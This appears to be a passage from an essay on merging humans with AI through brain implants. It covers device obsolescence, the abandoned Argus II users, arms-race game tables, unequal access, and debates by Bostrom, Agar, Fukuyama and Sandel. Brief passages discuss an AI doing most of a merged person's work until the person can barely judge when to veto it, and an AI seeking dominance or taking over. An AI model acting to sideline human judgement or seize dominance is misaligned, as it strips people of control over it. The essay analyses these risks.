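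Savulescu also quotes a reply by Riddle and Butler, who argue that particular features of a person can be obsolete for some purpose, but a person cannot be, because people do not exist to serve a purpose. Sparrow accepts that people would still have aims of their own and insists only that they would become the type of thing that goes out of date. The fear that people might come to regard themselves this way is plausible, but Sparrow doesn't show that they would really be products.

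The pace of progress is the weakest part of Sparrow's argument, and Savulescu notes that another commentator, Schaefer, challenges it. Sparrow mentions how long it would take to find out whether an edit had worked. Researchers would have to wait until the late 2040s to confirm that an edit made in 2030 had raised adult intelligence. New versions every year would therefore be based mostly on predictions, and parents might reasonably prefer an older edit whose results they could see.

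Part of the argument doesn't apply to implants, because surgeons can replace them. Vance points out that Noland Arbaugh's implant, as Neuralink's first, was by definition the worst the company would ever make. Better software has since improved it without another operation. But new electrodes would require one, and Sparrow warns that surgery can leave scar tissue or damage the nerves that a later device would need. Some implants might also work well only if the brain learns to use them in early childhood, which is why doctors give deaf children cochlear implants as early as they can.

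A woman who got her first implant at 25 and a new one every five years until she was 60 would have eight operations. If each carried a 2 per cent risk of a serious complication, her risk of having at least one would be about 15 per cent. She might sensibly skip some upgrades. If a faster link to a computer adds as little as the figures on human bandwidth suggest, an old implant could stay useful for years while the company improved the AI it connects to.

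Merging would therefore cause a milder form of this obsolescence than gene editing would. People without implants would also fall behind if the implants worked and enough others had them.

### When the manufacturer stops supporting the device

A device can become obsolete even if its user doesn't want to compete with anyone. In 2013 the Argus II, an implant made by the Californian company Second Sight, became the first artificial vision device to win FDA approval, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. It let people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the retina, see crude patches of light and dark. More than 350 people received one.

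Second Sight began phasing out the device in 2019 and then nearly collapsed for lack of money, as Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* recounts. In *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete*, the journalists Strickland and Harris (2022) describe spending a year finding out what happened to the users. One user, Ross Doerr, received his implant in 2019 and saw the lights on Christmas trees that winter. Early in 2020 he learned that he was eligible for software upgrades that could improve his vision. He then heard rumours about the company and rang his therapist there, according to *Their Bionic Eyes are now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022). She told him that she and her colleagues had just lost their jobs and that he would not be getting the upgrades.

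Barbara Campbell was changing trains at rush hour in a New York subway station when she heard three beeps and lost her artificial sight, Science Friday reported. The implant that provided it had failed after four years of use. A failed implant may interfere with MRI scans and be painful or expensive to remove, and one user was glad that his was not in his brain.

In August 2022 Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug-releasing implants. Nano Precision's shareholders received 77 per cent of the combined business, according to MedTech Dive. The business, later named Vivani, concentrated on weight-loss implants and put the vision technology into a subsidiary called Cortigent. Argus II users could expect a steady but dwindling supply of replacement parts and no further upgrades (StatNano, 2023). Cortigent hoped to raise $15 million on the stock market, partly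 to develop Orion, an implant that would give blind people some vision by stimulating the brain. MedTech Dive later counted seven employees at Cortigent, and in March 2026 Vivani was still amending the paperwork for the listing (Vivani Medical, 2026).

Early users take the biggest chance on a product, and they also run the greatest risk of being abandoned because there are so few of them. If a small support team costs $2 million a year, that is about $5,700 per user for 350 users, but only $20 per user for 100,000. A company short of money can save a lot by ending support for its early users.

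The ethicist Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks how far a company remains responsible for a device that has become part of someone. A regulator could require the company to set aside money for repairs and to deposit its designs and software where another firm could use them if the company closed. These measures would probably have helped Doerr and Campbell. They would help less with an implant that relied on a large AI in a data centre, because the AI would be expensive to run for a few hundred people.

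Only people with a device can become obsolete in this way, so merging creates this risk and cannot reduce it. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the person would have without the implant. A blind person whose implant fails has at least had some years of limited sight, while a healthy person who merges risks abilities that already work.

### When the brain no longer contributes

Sparrow imagines someone who never learns to read because an implant gives them direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer closes and replacement batteries run out, that person may be worse off than if they had never had the implant. But the ability to read would have become obsolete for them long before the device failed, since they had no reason to develop it.

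An adult's memory and judgement could also become obsolete, but more gradually. If a brain and an AI start out doing equal amounts of work, and the AI's capacity doubles every year while the brain's stays the same, the brain's share of the work falls from half to about 3 per cent in five years and 0.1 per cent in ten. That small share can still matter a great deal if it includes the decisions that everything else depends on.

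However, the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe in companies would affect those decisions too. A merged trader who stopped to approve each trade would lose money to one who let the AI decide. A student who expected an implant to do her mathematics would have little reason to learn any, and without it she could not tell when the implant was wrong.

The argument about institutions can also apply inside a single person. While the AI needs the brain's judgement to do its work well, neglecting that judgement makes the work worse. Once the AI no longer needs it, the person can influence the AI only by deliberate means such as a veto or an off switch. Someone who had lost the ability to assess the AI's work would have little idea when to use either. Her employer, meanwhile, would see a very successful employee and might take her as proof that merging keeps people useful.

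Only a merger can cause this. Merged people could resist it by regularly working without the AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. But the practice would take time, and people whose rivals had stopped practising would find it hardest to continue.

### An arms race between two people

People could face pressure to merge even if merging causes more kinds of obsolescence than it prevents, because going without an implant might be worse when others have one.

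Imagine Ana and Ben competing for a job worth 10 points to whoever gets it. Without implants, each has an even chance, which is worth 5 points on average. Getting an implant means losing 3 points in money, pain and risk. If only one of them has it, that person is certain to get the job. If both have it, their chances are even again.

| | Ben goes without | Ben gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes without** | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 0, Ben 7 |
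| **Ana gets the implant** | Ana 7, Ben 0 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Ana does better with the implant whatever Ben decides. If he goes without, she gets 7 points instead of 5, and if he gets one, she gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for Ben, so they both buy implants and end up with 2 points each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had bought one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

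The result can change if the implant also benefits its owner regardless of who gets the job. Suppose it improves the owner's memory and so adds 4 points to their life.

| | Ben goes without | Ben gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes without** | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 0, Ben 11 |
| **Ana gets the implant** | Ana 11, Ben 0 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

Both still choose the implant, but now each is one point better off than if neither had. In this example, the competition leaves them better off whenever the implant's own value is greater than its cost.

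A later upgrade could undo that gain. If a new model also takes away 3 points and determines who gets the next job, but improves memory by only 1 more point, both will buy it and each will be 2 points worse off than if neither had. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". He suggests people might rationally prefer a ban on enhancements they would each choose if available. Governments could enforce a ban partly by regulating surgeons. A ban would leave Ana and Ben each 3 points better off in the first table, but 1 point worse off in the second. Regulators would have to guess an implant's own value before many people had lived with it.

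Musk could object that Ana and Ben's real rival is AI, which a ban on implants would not restrain. If an AI would take the job from any unenhanced person, they would both get nothing without implants, so the 2 points they get in the first table when both have implants would be an improvement. But that assumes an implant would let them beat the AI. If the AI would get the job anyway, the implants would leave them each 3 points worse off.

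### Waiting to have children

People may feel this pressure before an enhancing implant exists. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or similar technology can augment the children's intelligence. Nobody is forcing him to wait, and Erler and Müller think civilians are unlikely to be coerced into accepting brain implants in the foreseeable future. They worry more about soldiers, who have to obey orders. But even without coercion, a parent who expects other people's children to have implants may fear that a child without one would be in Ben's position, with no chance of the job.

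Waiting to have a child makes sense only if an implant has to go in during early childhood. Otherwise, a child born now could decide about getting one as an adult. Even if it has to go in early, a parent who waits for the first implant will have the same reason to wait for a better one. Sparrow concludes that, with rapid progress, it would never be the right time to conceive, because next year's child could always have something better.

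Savulescu's discussion of gene editing raises a further difficulty. A child conceived ten years later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so be a different person. Wang's delay would therefore lead to a different child being born, perhaps with an implant, rather than give any particular child a better life.

### Unequal access

There is no arms race if Ana can afford an implant and Ben can't. She gets 7 points in the first table and 11 in the second, while he gets nothing in either. Together they waste less than if both had bought one, but Ben has lost his even chance of the job.

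If enhancement arrived soon, access to it would probably be unequal. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* notes that genetic enhancement introduced today would reach only the privileged few with access to advanced fertility services. Falling prices might not solve the problem. Sparrow observes that a given feature of a phone or camera gets cheaper over time while the newest models stay expensive, so poorer people might always have implants several years out of date.

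Ben might still benefit if the implant made Ana more productive, for example if she became a scientist and discovered a treatment he needed. Sparrow acknowledges that enhancements could help other people, and that taxes could pass on some of the extra wealth. He doubts this would be enough, because people whose basic needs are met care a lot about how they compare with others, and because recent technological progress has not made rich societies more willing to share.

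Savulescu replies that a society doesn't have to leave enhancement to the market. Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Genomic Obsolescence*, want legal and economic measures to keep people equal, and Savulescu mentions a proposal by Gray and Gorin to tax enhancement. Savulescu is right that the outcome depends on policy. But Sparrow points out that a government would have to keep replacing everyone's enhancements as they went out of date. In a country with 50 million adults, giving each one a $20,000 implant every five years would cost $200 billion a year.

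The public benefit of that spending would depend on why people wanted the implant. If it only helped them compete, a government that spent 6 points of taxpayers' money to buy one each for Ana and Ben would make the contest fair, but each one's chance of getting the job would be no better than if neither had an implant.

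## Whether a future of merged humans would be a loss

An implant that gets its owner a job may still leave them with a worse life. Even if merging works as its advocates hope, so that the devices are safe, merged people survive the process and AI doesn't displace them, it would be an open question whether this future was better than one in which people stayed as they are, and for whom.

### The case for becoming posthuman

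In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman. He calls a being posthuman if at least one of its general capacities greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling, which includes enjoying life and responding fittingly to other people. He does not address whether this is feasible, what it would cost or how it would affect society.

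Bostrom starts with the ways people already try to protect and improve themselves, such as fitting airbags, seeing doctors, paying for schools and drinking coffee to stay alert. People with greater abilities don't seem to want improvement any less. Gifted musicians appear at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal. If every gain within the human range is worth having, he thinks it would be odd for further gains to stop being valuable just beyond it.

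Bostrom imagines the change happening in steps. At first a person concentrates better, hears more in music and gives up four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band. Much later, on their 170th birthday, they are sharing thoughts that no unenhanced human could follow. He thinks people are most likely to remain themselves if the changes are gradual, if they freely choose each one, and if they keep their memories, relationships and old abilities.

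His evidence supports the case for better health more strongly than the case for merging. Healthy 90-year-olds can judge from experience whether another year is worth living, but nobody has lived with a mind that is partly AI. The capacities he praises also have to be the person's own, because an implant that analysed a symphony and reported the result would not give its owner the deeper enjoyment he describes.

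People's agreement to each step may also be weak evidence. In a survey Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or older, yet 64 per cent said that reaching that age would be worth a lifetime of eating carefully, exercising and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. He sees this as a reason to doubt people who say they don't want longer lives. But if the wording of a question can change so many answers, people might also accept an enhancement because of how a company described it.

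### Agar's limit

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports some enhancement and had earlier defended parents' use of reproductive technology to enhance their children (Bronstein, 2010, *Book review*). But he opposes radical enhancement, which he defines as improvement "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in Blackford, 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). Moderate enhancement stays within or close to present limits. A drug that gave someone an excellent memory would be moderate, while a mind far beyond Einstein's would be radical.

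Agar (2010) holds in *Humanity's end* that the value of an experience depends partly on the species having it. If he is right, Bostrom's argument about gains just outside the human range is much weaker. It would be no coincidence if gains stopped mattering in the same way somewhere beyond that range, because people's values developed around human abilities.

A review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar's 2014 book, describes his example of a chess player with a brain chip as powerful as Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second. The player could compete with the machine but would miss Garry Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years. Agar accepts that radical enhancement would be useful, since it might produce scientists brilliant enough to cure cancer. He objects that activities people value for their own sake would lose that value.

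This is a serious problem for merging in particular, because an AI that nobody had merged with could also cure cancer. The usefulness of the results is therefore no reason to merge. Advocates need to show that merged people's lives would be better from the inside, which Agar denies.

The reviewer finds Agar's predictions too speculative and replies that people who were bored by today's hardest problems could find harder ones. That is a good answer for enhanced people but a weaker one for everyone else. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) explains that Agar also expects unenhanced scientists to find it deeply unsatisfying to accept conclusions they have no hope of understanding.

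### When the choice changes the person choosing

Agar compares radical enhancement to the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but can no longer love, and they consider their new lives much better. A merged person's approval of the change could be equally misleading. Bostrom, by contrast, compares present humans to children, who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Present humans may be just as poor at judging posthuman feelings.

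Agar concludes that people should judge radical enhancement by the values they have now. Blackford thinks they may have no alternative, but adds that their present values include some openness to change. Someone who moves abroad may expect to come back with different tastes and not mind. Blackford doubts that this openness extends to something as unprecedented as radical enhancement, so he sees some reason to go slowly.

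Brennan proposes that each generation improve moderately on the last until people have abilities that would look radical today. To spare any individual a radical change, the enhancements must have only moderate effects compared with that person's own abilities from the age of two. Parents would therefore have to choose some enhancements before birth or in early childhood. This approach avoids a sudden break with a person's earlier values, but the children can't give the consent that Bostrom's conditions would require. It would also take generations, so it wouldn't help people who want to merge with AI to keep up with it.

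### Fukuyama on equality

When *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argues that equal rights depend on a belief that all people share a human essence, which matters more than differences in beauty or intelligence. He asks what rights people who change that essence will claim over those left behind.

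Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, replies that a visitor from space with consciousness and a moral sense would deserve respect even without a human essence. People are equal under the law despite their different abilities, and he sees no reason why enhanced people could not be too. This shows only that equal rights could survive enhancement. Agar fears that radically enhanced "post-persons" might rank above people, much as rescuers at a fire save a person before a cat. The reviewer of his book suggests that beings with better moral judgement might treat people more kindly than people treat animals. Nobody knows which is more likely, but if Agar were right, people would be poorly placed to object.

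Fukuyama also argues that good traits are bound up with bad ones, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Bostrom's 2004 reply doesn't address this argument. The argument raises a real concern about implants that regulate emotion, because someone who had the AI remove their jealousy might care less about their partner. But some traits may be easier to separate than Fukuyama thinks, so the concern is a stronger reason to test these implants slowly and make their effects reversible than to ban them.

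### Sandel on mastery

In *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (2002), the philosopher Michael Sandel imagines a baseball player whose implanted chips perfect every swing, and says the home runs are the achievements of the player's inventor. The example closely resembles merging with AI, but Sandel thinks the deeper danger is a "drive to mastery", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to satisfy human desires. People who succeeded, he thinks, would stop seeing their talents as gifts they did not wholly earn, and would lose the humility that comes with seeing them that way.

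Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers a similar appeal to nature's gifts by the bioethicist Leon Kass, pointing out that those gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, which people are right to refuse. Kamm's *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006) questions whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement, and whether such a desire could make it wrong. A woman who wants a better memory so that she can learn her grandchildren's language is not trying to conquer nature. Sandel's objection applies better to people who want to merge with AI so that humans can remain the dominant species.

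### Whether merging would be extinction

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who thinks posthumans should replace humanity. It argues that his "one team" of humans and AI would require people to become digital beings of the same kind as the AI. It quotes a 2016 interview in which Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version of the merge" and added, "I'd love that." The essay concludes that the merge Altman proposes as a way to avoid human extinction would itself cause it.

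Extinction normally means the end of a biological species, but people fear it mostly because they expect to die or to lose what they care about. These losses can happen separately. If everyone lived to 90 and nobody had children, the species would end without anyone dying early. A language can also disappear while everyone who grew up speaking it is still alive.

| Future | Does the species end? | Do people die? | Do they lose what they valued? |
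|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets an implant, keeps a living body and can have children | No | Not because of the implant | Perhaps, if the AI changes what they care about |
| Everyone uploads and discards the body | Yes | Yes, unless an upload is the same person | Friendships and memories might last, but not bodily life |
| Some people upload and others refuse | Not while the others can live and have children | Those who upload may die | It depends on how the two groups treat each other |
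| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

Truthdig's charge holds for universal uploading, which would leave no living members of *Homo sapiens* even if the uploads called themselves human, but it doesn't hold for implants. A woman who gets a cochlear implant still belongs to the same species, and so would a woman who got an AI implant. Altman's interview shows that he would welcome uploading, but not that he thinks every merge must end in it.

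Truthdig also compares Altman to a surgeon who recommends an operation because it will make the patient die young. The comparison is fair only if uploading kills people, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. The human species could end without anyone dying if people survive uploading, but if they don't, billions would have made a terrible mistake by choosing it.

Whether a future of merged humans would be a loss depends on what people value. A grandfather who wants his descendants to be kind and curious might be happy with digital ones, but if he also hopes they will swim in the lake he swam in and give birth to children, he would lose something even if they were delighted with their lives.

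Truthdig claims that, according to Altman, AI and merged people would enslave everyone who refused to merge. But it quotes him saying only that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", which doesn't cover what merged people would do. Truthdig is still right to ask what would happen to people who refused, or whom the technology's owners shut out, because a promise that merging would put humans and AI on one team offers little to people who don't merge.

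### Options besides merging and fading away

Altman's choice between merging and fading away leaves out the option of not building superintelligence, at least for a long time. Altman thinks this is unrealistic because scientific advances "eventually" happen if physics allows them, but "eventually" could mean centuries from now. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, for example, and nobody has yet credibly reported cloning a person. Superintelligence could bring far more money and power than cloning, so it would be much harder to hold back. Still, if governments managed the worldwide coordination Altman calls for, they might also be able to agree on a delay.

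People might also live beside a superintelligence without merging with it. Altman expects the two sides to fight for dominance, but an AI need not seek dominance unless its developers build it to or fail to prevent it. An advocate of merging could reply that an AI with almost any goal might find power useful. But merging is safe only with an AI that is already aligned, and people could probably live safely beside such an AI too.

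Peaceful coexistence could still leave people with little influence, so they would need laws to secure their income and their vote. They could also adopt the moderate enhancements that Agar supports, such as better memory and health. Alternatively, humanity could divide. Blackford notes that the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that one part of humanity would develop "a fully balanced humanity" while the other went "groping unsteadily beyond it".

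People who live beside AI for 50 years can still decide to merge, but people who have uploaded and discarded their bodies may be unable to reverse that decision.

### What people who refuse would be owed

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom says it is crucial that nobody impose a single answer on everyone. He trusts laws to protect the unenhanced, and observes that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already band together and enslave the shortest tenth but don't. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because height gives people very little power over others. Bostrom accepts that beings able to take over the planet would be different, and says anyone who created one would have to ensure it was humane.

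A right to refuse an implant would mean little if it only protected people from forced surgery. A man without an implant would also need to see a doctor, open a bank account and challenge an official decision in words he could follow. If employers no longer wanted unmerged workers, he would need another source of income. The Amish live without much modern technology in the United States, but they own land and the courts protect them. In 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

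A person who chose not to merge might also be blamed for his limits. *Enhancement, hybris, and solidarity* (2019) describes Sandel's later argument that enhancement would cause an "explosion of responsibility" and weaken solidarity. For example, if an unmerged driver had an accident, an insurer might refuse to pay because he had chosen to keep his slow reactions. The article objects that Sandel's idea of solidarity leaves little room for individual differences. A society that took those differences seriously could support the driver because he was entitled to live differently, not only because his limits were bad luck.

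Merged people would owe something to the first volunteers as well. Agar argues that few healthy, well-off people would risk their lives in trials of radical life extension, so researchers would end up paying the poor and desperate to take part. Trials of enhancing implants could have the same problem. Compensation and lifelong medical care would help, but someone who needs the money badly enough may not feel free to refuse.

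Unmerged people would do best to secure these protections while the economy still needed their labor, when they would have the kind of leverage strikers have. A later majority of merged voters could still repeal the protections.

### Which steps could be reversed

A woman who relies on an AI service can cancel it, though she may have to relearn what she has forgotten. Surgeons can remove an implant that only reads her brain, at the risk of another operation. If the implant stimulates her brain, some of its effects may remain after removal. If it has replaced brain tissue, removing it would leave her without the functions that tissue performed. Destructive uploading cannot be reversed, because it destroys the brain.

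Even a reversible step may also be permanent in practice, because a merged person, like a long-standing member of a hivemind, may no longer want to go back. A trial separation would help here too. People could spend a month with the AI switched off and then decide whether to resume. If they could still use their old abilities and chose to resume, that would be much better evidence that merged life was good than the contentment of people with no way back. The break would have to last until any dependence wore off, because dependence can make people go back to things that are bad for them.

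Societies could find it harder to go back than individuals would. If every school taught through implants for 40 years, few teachers would remember how to teach a child without one. A community of unmerged people would preserve that knowledge, so merged people would have a practical reason to protect those who refuse.
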